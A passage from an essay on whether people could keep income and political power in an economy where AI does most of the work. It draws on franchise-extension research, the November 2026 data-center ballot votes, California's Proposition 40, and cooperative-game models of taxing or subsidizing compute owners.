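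Norway is only a mild test of what happens when a government stops needing people, since most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil and gas and its citizens do most of its work. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates come closer. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of their residents and do most of the work, yet receive far less from the government than citizens do. Citizens get generous benefits and often hold government jobs, although the economy hardly needs their labor. Neither group can vote the rulers out, however, and the rulers still want the citizens' loyalty. These countries suggest that people can keep a high income without being economically useful, but they don't show that people can keep political power.

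### Why elites shared the vote

If elites extended the vote because they needed or feared ordinary people, the vote might be less secure once they no longer do. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites gave up power to prevent revolution. Elites could have promised money instead, but poor people could threaten revolt only at certain moments and had no reason to trust that payments would continue after the danger had passed. The vote made the promise more credible because it gave the poor lasting influence over taxes.

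Suppose that in the economy after AI, workers can revolt only one year in twenty. A revolt would destroy most of the compute but leave each worker with 10 a year from then on. Even if the owners gave away the whole output that year, about 112 per worker, workers would get 1 in each of the other nineteen years. They would average 6.6 a year, which is less than 10, so they would still revolt. A vote that secured each worker 20 every year would prevent this and leave each owner with 829.

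If workers could revolt one year in five, the owners could keep the peace by paying each worker 46 in those years, without sharing the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, whose socialist movement was organized enough to be a constant threat, got a welfare state before full democracy.

Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) tested the theory in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, using two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighboring countries, which could alarm a government without being caused by its own reforms. Unrest within a country is a poor measure because reform can itself calm or encourage protesters. They found that countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighboring countries. They also found some evidence that wars led to reform, but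 little support for other theories.

In 1830 and 1831, farm laborers in England rioted over low pay and the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831, and Parliament extended the right to vote the following year.

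So workers whom machines were replacing did help bring about political change. But the reform of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men with property, and most farm laborers didn't get it until 1884. The courts hanged 19 rioters and sent nearly 500 to Australia. The case also differs from a fully automated economy because farmers still needed laborers for much of the year, and the government needed human soldiers to put down the riots.

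Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) offer a rival account in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* When few people can vote, politicians win by doing favors for small groups. When many can vote, such favors win too few votes to justify their cost, so politicians offer public services instead. Most of the elite may prefer this because they are tired of paying for favors to others. Lizzeri and Persico apply the argument to nineteenth-century Britain, where crowded cities badly needed clean water and sewers.

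On this account, elites can have a reason to share the vote without fearing the poor or needing their labor, but only if they want the same public services. Wealthy Victorians could catch cholera from a dirty city, but owners of compute might be able to buy most of what they need privately.

Even if Acemoglu and Robinson are right about why people got the vote, people may keep it for other reasons. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because the government was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds have kept the vote for more than fifty years. The right outlasted one of the reasons for it, although young Americans continued to work, pay taxes and volunteer for the army.

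In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites have more reason to overthrow a democracy when inequality is high, because redistribution then costs them more. By that reasoning, AI would give owners a stronger motive to take the vote away while making it harder for workers to resist.

Economic usefulness doesn't guarantee the vote either. Black workers were essential to the economy of the American South after slavery, yet Southern states took the vote away from most of them. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Landowners could keep using Black workers' labor after they lost the vote, and the federal government did not step in. Political rights therefore depend heavily on whether someone will enforce them, and people's economic usefulness is at best one reason to do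 so.

### Pensioners and severely disabled people

Some groups in rich democracies already receive a great deal of public money even though few employers need their labor. The largest is retired people, who can't threaten to stop working but do vote. In 2024, about 75 percent of American citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with about 48 percent of those aged 18 to 24.

Other voters also have reasons to support pensions. Most expect to grow old, and many would otherwise have to support their parents. People tend to think that pensioners have earned their benefits by working. But owners of compute would not expect to become workers, and few would have to support one. People who had never found a job could not say they had earned benefits by working. In the United States, taxes on current wages pay for most public pensions, so a country that funded benefits this way would need to find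 the money elsewhere if AI did most of the work.

Severely disabled people are a harder test because some have never worked and never will. Many American states also let courts take the vote away from people under guardianship. Severely disabled people still keep legal rights and receive expensive care, which is good evidence that a society can protect people without needing anything from them.

But they have often relied on relatives to enforce those rights. In 1972, parents of residents at Willowbrook, an overcrowded state institution in New York, sued over conditions there. In a 1975 settlement, the state agreed to move most residents to smaller homes in the community. The parents could vote, hire lawyers and talk to journalists, and they had independent courts to turn to.

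Nazi Germany treated disabled people as a burden, and its citizens had no such protections. By August 1941, the state had murdered about 70,000 patients in gas chambers. Hitler then halted these gassings after relatives and clergy objected, while his government wanted public support for the war. Doctors and nurses kept killing patients with starvation and drugs until 1945. The relatives' influence was limited even though the regime still needed them as workers and soldiers.

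In these examples, a productive majority supports a smaller group. After AI, nine-tenths of the people in the thousand-person economy would need support. If every owner looked after five relatives, 400 workers would still have nobody to support them. But workers would make up most of the electorate, so unlike disabled people they would not have to rely on other people's votes. They would be in a strong position if officials obeyed election results, but a very weak one if officials did not.

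### The data-center votes of November 2026

Voters can still hinder AI investment. On November 3, 2026, towns and counties in ten American states held 41 votes on data centers. Only Harwood, North Dakota, voted against a limit, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Result | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Full or partial bans approved | 17 |
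| Six-month pauses approved | 3 |
| Other binding limits approved | 5 |
| Proposals to allow or advance projects rejected | 6 |
| Non-binding votes against data centers | 9 |
| Proposed limit rejected | 1 |

Most such measures came from residents rather than officials. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) cites a September count in which 31 of 38 had qualified through citizens' petitions. Some councils have gone further since the election. The council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its ban on new applications until June 30, 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

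These votes are evidence that a determined local majority can defeat some of the richest companies in the world. The voters also used leverage that doesn't come from labor, because data centers would still need land, electricity and permits if AI did all the work.

But a single town has little of this leverage if companies can build elsewhere. Suppose the owners of compute need 20 sites and 100 towns could host one. The owners could still build every site even if 80 towns refused. A statewide or national limit would be much harder to avoid, but none of the measures was statewide. Montminy reports that campaigners in Ohio tried to ban data centers above 25 megawatts across the state and failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed. The limits that passed were mostly in small and rural communities, according to Industrial Info Resources.

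Voters were also asking for something other than a share of AI's income. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists concerns about electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. A town can address these concerns by keeping a data center out, but that doesn't give its residents any of the profits. To get a share, they would have to tax the compute or charge for permission to build, and make sure companies paid.

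The votes also took place in an economy that still depends on people. Workers receive more than half of American business output, and the officials who enforce a building ban are human. So while the results are good evidence that votes count in 2026, they are weak evidence that votes would still count if governments and companies needed almost no human labor.

People abroad could not take part in these votes, although AI may replace their labor too. Colonial powers exploited people in Latin America, Africa and South Asia but depended on their labor. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes a worst case for poorer countries in these regions, in which an economy run by AI needs people there neither as workers nor as customers, and their political leverage collapses. Lechuga López and Lara think a less extreme outcome, in which existing inequalities grow, is more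 likely. Even in the worst case, these countries would have land and natural resources that others wanted, but outsiders might be able to use them with very little help from local people.

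## Whether a fairer division can be made to hold

A fair target could still last if the owners chose not to leave. In the thousand-person economy after AI, paying each worker 10 leaves each owner with 919, but an owner could make 1,000 by leaving. The owners might stay if leaving were costly, if somebody else paid each owner the missing 81, or if they cared enough about the workers.

### Making it costly to leave

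The epsilon-core is a version of the core that contains every division from which no coalition could gain more than a set amount, ε (epsilon), by leaving. Zick, Polukarov and Jennings (2013), in *Taxation and Stability in Cooperative Games*, interpret ε as either the trouble of leaving or a tax that an outside authority charges coalitions that leave. The tax can be a lump sum, an amount per member, or a proportion of what the coalition could make alone.

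Suppose k owners leave with m workers. The target gives them 919k + 10m, and on their own they could make 1,000k + m, so they gain 81k − 9m by leaving. They gain most if all 100 owners leave and take no workers.

| How leaving is charged | Smallest charge that makes 10 per worker stable |
|---|---|
| One lump sum per coalition | 8,100 |
| An amount per member | 81 |
| A proportion of what the coalition could make alone | 8.1% |

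These charges cost the 100 owners the same if they leave together, but they affect smaller groups differently. A lump sum of 5,000 would stop an owner from leaving alone to gain 81, but if all the owners left, they could split it and still gain 3,100. A lump sum therefore protects workers only while the owners are poorly organized. Much of the cost of a rival AI system is a lump sum, because developing a model costs about the same however many people use it.

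If the charge deters every coalition from leaving, nobody pays it, so there is still 100,900 to divide. Zick and colleagues also show that the smallest charge that works takes from each blocking coalition only what it would gain by leaving. Here that is 81 for each owner who leaves, minus 9 for each worker who leaves with them. An owner who left with nine workers would owe nothing, because the ten would make 1,009, the same as they get under the target.

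The more it costs owners to leave, the more generous the target for workers can be. If leaving cost the owners half of what they could make alone, each worker could get about 57. Whether the cost grows with the economy also matters. If compute grew tenfold, a cost of 8.1 percent would support pay of 91, but a fixed cost of 81 per owner would still support only 10.

Some of these costs could come from supply chains, since departing owners would still need new chips. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* suggests that hardware might physically wear out at 5 percent a year. At that rate, an owner who couldn't buy replacements would make about 903 after two years, less than the 919 on offer. But the threat of cutting off chips would work only if every supplier refused to sell, and only until the owners' own machines could make them.

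Wealthy people seem to find it quite hard to leave today. Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2024), in *Taxing Top Wealth*, estimate that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent. If wealth earns 5 percent a year, taking 8.1 percent of an owner's income is equivalent to a wealth tax of about 0.4 percent, so by this estimate fewer than one owner in a hundred would leave.

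The response can be sharper at first. *Curbing Tax Flight* (Blandhol 2025) found that when Norway raised its wealth tax, the share of affected households that left the country in a year rose from 0.2 percent to more than 2 percent. Of the households that left, 40 percent owned firms, and those firms' revenues fell by an average of 12.6 percent compared with firms whose owners stayed. The paper also examines whether governments should tax people for leaving. Such a tax would be a real-life version of ε.

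These studies follow people who moved. Owners of compute might be able to stay at home and move only the compute.

### Taxes on capital and capital flight

A tax that applied to compute everywhere would remove the reason to leave, because a departing owner would still keep only 919. Trammell and Patel recommend such a tax, global and steeply progressive, but for three reasons they expect automation to make it harder to enforce.

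1. Owners can move capital by building the next machines elsewhere, and they will do this faster as capital grows and wears out faster. At a return of 5 percent a year, an investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries needs around a decade to have twice as much in the one with lower taxes. At 100 percent, it takes a year.
2. Factories need skilled workers nearby today. Once robots do the work, owners can build almost anywhere.
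3. New technology may let owners put capital in international waters or in space, where no country has jurisdiction.

Graphics chips lose about 30 percent of their value each year. An owner who bought all replacements abroad would therefore have more than half of the compute's value there after two years, without moving any existing chips.

Governments can pressure tax havens now because havens have small economies. In 2010, the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that didn't report American customers. Trammell and Patel fear that a haven could attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it. If a haven started with 1 percent of the world's capital and doubled it every year, while the rest of the world's capital grew by 10 percent a year, the haven would have more capital than the rest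 of the world combined within eight years.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* objects that owners can escape even a global tax by saving less. They then build fewer machines, and wages fall because workers have less equipment. The essay makes this argument about the years in which labor still matters, and the argument's strength depends on how much labor matters.

Suppose a government takes 8.1 percent of the income from capital and gives it to workers, and this drives away half the capital. In the economy before AI, a worker's pay falls from 1.67 to 1.18 and the tax gives back only about 0.10, so workers lose. After AI, if people and AI still do some things better together, pay falls from 2.67 to 2.18 but the tax adds 4.60, so workers gain. Capital flight is therefore a good reason not to rush into heavy capital taxes while most people live on wages, but a much weaker one once they don't.

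In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi thinks a worldwide tax on capital would be quite feasible if the most powerful actors wanted one, since governments can restrict the movement of capital and impose their will on weaker countries. He doubts that voters will still be among those actors once they have neither economic nor military power. He also thinks most threats to leave over ordinary taxes are bluffs, but expects people to flee wealth taxes.

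Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public fund on what they sell in a country, wherever they keep their capital. This could work well as long as companies want the country's customers. In the example, though, the workers earn a total of only 900 once the owners have gone, so a levy on sales to them could never raise 8,100.

California tried to limit flight by law in 2026. Its Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of about 200 billionaires, raising a projected $100 billion. According to the California Budget & Policy Center, the tax applied to billionaires who lived in the state at the beginning of 2026, so leaving later would not have avoided it unless a court intervened. Fortune (2026) reported that six of the state's 214 billionaires had left in time. They would have paid $27 billion, roughly a quarter of the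 total, so a few departures can greatly reduce revenue when wealth is so concentrated. Setting the residency date in the past also works best when owners don't expect it, because those who expect a second tax can leave before it.

The state might still have come out ahead. Its billionaires had paid $4.1 billion in income tax the year before. Bove (2026), in *Even if every California billionaire left tomorrow, it would take 25 years*, reports a calculation that if they all left, the state would take about 25 years to lose as much income tax as the wealth tax raised. The Hoover Institution put the gain nearer $40 billion and warned that it could turn into a loss.

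The owners, however, could campaign against the tax, which was cheaper than leaving. According to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026), the main group against the tax raised $333.1 million, mostly from billionaires. That is about 0.3 percent of what the tax was supposed to raise. LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reported that opponents outspent supporters by more than 10 to 1. The measure lost, though voters may have had other reasons to reject it, including the warnings of Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat. The epsilon-core tests only whether owners would gain by leaving, so a target that passes can still fail because owners stay and get the rules changed.

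### Paying the owners to stay

Somebody could make it better to stay instead of making it worse to leave. In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) imagine an outside party that pays the participants on condition that nobody leaves. The cost of stability is the smallest such payment that gives the game at least one stable division. In the three-person voting game, where any two people can take the whole unit, it is half a unit. Each person then gets 0.5, so every pair already has the 1 unit it could take by leaving.

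When any majority of the thousand people can seize all the compute in working order, no division is stable without an outside payment of about 99,600, almost as much as the economy produces. That is how much an outsider would have to add for every group of 501 people to receive at least what they could take.

If nobody can seize anything, the economy after AI has a stable division, so its cost of stability is zero. But that division pays each worker 1. To pay each worker 10 and still leave each owner with 1,000, an outsider would have to add 8,100, or about 8 percent of output. Giving each worker 9 directly would cost the same, so the outsider might as well do that.

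*Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) notes that a subsidy can be a fixed amount or a proportion of the total. A fixed payment of 8,100 would keep workers at 10 however rich the economy became, while a proportional payment would grow with the economy.

The money must come from someone outside the game. If a government raised the 8,100 by taxing the owners, each owner would be back at 919 and would leave. A rich country could subsidize a poorer one, or a foundation could support an AI system that serves one city. But when an AI's target covers all of humanity, nobody is outside the game to pay. Governments could borrow the money for a while, but somebody inside the arrangement would have to repay it.

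A gain from cooperation could replace the outside payer. If people and AI produced an extra 8,100 by staying together, all of it could go to the workers under the target without making any owner worse off. This works only if the owners could not get the gain without the workers, a condition that fails in the additive economy.

### How much the owners would have to care

The owners might also stay because they care about the workers. To see how much they would have to care, suppose everyone's utility is the logarithm of their income, so doubling a person's income adds the same utility however rich they are. Each owner maximizes their own utility plus a weight times the sum of the workers' utilities, where a weight of 1 means caring about each worker as much as about oneself.

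If the owners decide together whether to stay or leave:

1. Staying gives each owner 919 instead of 1,000. The loss is ln(1,000/919), or about 0.0845.
2. Leaving cuts each worker's income from 10 to 1. The 900 workers lose 900 × ln 10, or about 2,072.
3. The owners prefer to stay if the weight times 2,072 is more than 0.0845, so the weight must be above about 0.00004.

At that weight, an owner cares less than 4 percent as much about all 900 workers together as about themselves.

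But an owner who leaves alone withdraws only 81 of the 8,100 that the owners give the workers. Each worker's income falls from 10 to 9.91, and the sum of the workers' utilities falls by 900 × ln(10/9.91), or about 8.14. To stay, the owner now needs a weight of about 0.01, which is about 250 times as large. An owner with that weight cares nine times as much about the workers together as about his or her own utility.

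This is a free-rider problem. Every owner who cares about the workers benefits when the others support them, so each would like the others to pay. The table shows what happens if every owner has the same weight and can either pay 81 or leave.

| Weight on workers' utility | If each owner decides alone | If all owners decide together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | Nobody pays, workers get 1 | They refuse, workers get 1 |
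| 0.0005 | Nobody pays, workers get 1 | They agree, workers get 10 |
| 0.005 | 42 owners pay, workers get 4.78 | They agree, workers get 10 |
| 0.02 | All pay, workers get 10 | They agree, workers get 10 |

In the second row, every owner would rather that all of them paid than that none did, yet nobody pays. A binding collective commitment solves this. Each owner could agree to pay if the other 99 do, with the scheme ending if anyone leaves. The full 8,100 would then depend on each owner's decision, and a weight of 0.00004 would be enough for them to pay.

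The owners might not carry out that threat. If one left, the other 99 could still give each worker 9.91, and owners who care about the workers would not want to cut them off just to punish the one who left. A threat to penalize only that owner would be more believable, and a compulsory tax does this. An owner who would never donate 81 can therefore sensibly vote for a tax of 81.

Owners who could choose the tax might set it lower. At a weight of 0.00004, they barely prefer giving workers 10 to giving them nothing extra, and they would most like to give about 4. They would need a weight of about 0.00011 to choose 10.

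These small weights also depend on the assumption that extra income matters much less to the rich. If an extra unit of income were worth the same to everyone, owners deciding together would need a weight of 0.01, and an owner deciding alone would need 1.

### Whether abundance makes sharing cheap

The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Big Think that "it generally becomes easier to be generous if you're doing well." *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of his 2014 book, says that people without capital might live on a small fraction of other people's wealth, received through charity or redistribution.

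The example supports this if the workers' income stays fixed while the economy grows:

| Units of compute | Worker's income | Weight needed if owners decide together | Weight needed if an owner decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.00004 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.000004 | 0.001 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.00000004 | 0.00001 |
| 100,000 | 91 | 0.00002 | 0.009 |

With a thousand times as much compute, an owner would stay even without a collective commitment at a weight of 0.00001, because giving up 81 out of a million is hardly noticeable. Abundance can therefore make a decent minimum cheaper to provide and also overcome the free-rider problem. It helps much less with a constant share. If the workers' income grows with the economy, as in the last row, owners keep giving up 8.1 percent, and an owner deciding alone needs almost as much concern for the workers as before.

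*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* makes a related argument about greed. Suppose a party has 1 today, and AI could provide 1,000 to divide. With logarithmic utility, the party would gain 6.2 from getting half and 6.8 from getting 90 percent. It would do better to accept half if holding out for 90 percent added more than about a 9 percent risk of gaining nothing. With only 4 to divide, it would take a risk of up to 46 percent. But getting 90 percent instead of half adds about 0.59 in utility in both cases, so abundance discourages greed only if greed is risky. In the additive economy, the owners can leave without any risk.

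Some people may care more about their relative wealth than their absolute wealth. Trammell and Patel point out that anyone who wants to keep a high place in the wealth distribution should save almost everything, because once capital produces nearly all income, a family that spends its fortune may never catch up.

Suppose two owners reinvest everything they keep, but one gives away 8.1 percent of income every year. After 50 years, the other owner will be about 45 percent richer if capital earns 10 percent a year, and almost eight times as rich if it earns 100 percent. Faster growth therefore means that giving puts an owner further behind, which matters to people who compete over rank or for things that AI can't multiply, such as the most beautiful beaches or political influence. A tax that takes the same proportion from every owner would leave their ranking unchanged, so status-seekers might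 accept it even if they would never give alone.

Recent experience suggests that wealth alone doesn't make people welcome redistribution. Bove reports that the wealth of California's billionaires grew 30-fold over 40 years, yet many of them paid to defeat a 5 percent tax. This doesn't prove that they are unwilling to share, since they may have objected to the tax's design, and some give to charity.

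Zvi notes that a very small tax would let everyone live extremely well in such a rich world. He would happily let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now. His main worry about inequality is that wealth turns into power. An owner who wants power may see even a cheap transfer as help for a rival.

### AI systems that enforce commitments

Trammell and Patel see a tenuous hope that AI could help governments tax capital. AI systems might detect cheating quickly and carry out punishments even when doing so hurts the people who ordered them. That would fix the weakness in the owners' agreement, which is that the 99 who remained would not want to enforce their threat.

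In the additive economy, this ability favors sharing. An owner can already gain 81 by leaving alone, so owners don't need help coordinating to leave, but they do need it to overcome the free-rider problem. If a rival system has a large fixed cost, such as 5,000, owners gain only if enough of them leave together, and each may fear paying for a system that the others never join. AI that enforced their promises to one another would remove this fear and make leaving easier.

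Owners could also use commitments to keep their wealth from being shared later. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to invest in ways to prevent every later generation from spending the fortune. An heir who wanted to support the workers might then be unable to.

If people promised to insure one another before they knew who would own compute, an AI could hold the eventual owners to that promise. But the AI would need real control over the compute, and the future owners would have to grant it that control before they had a reason to refuse.
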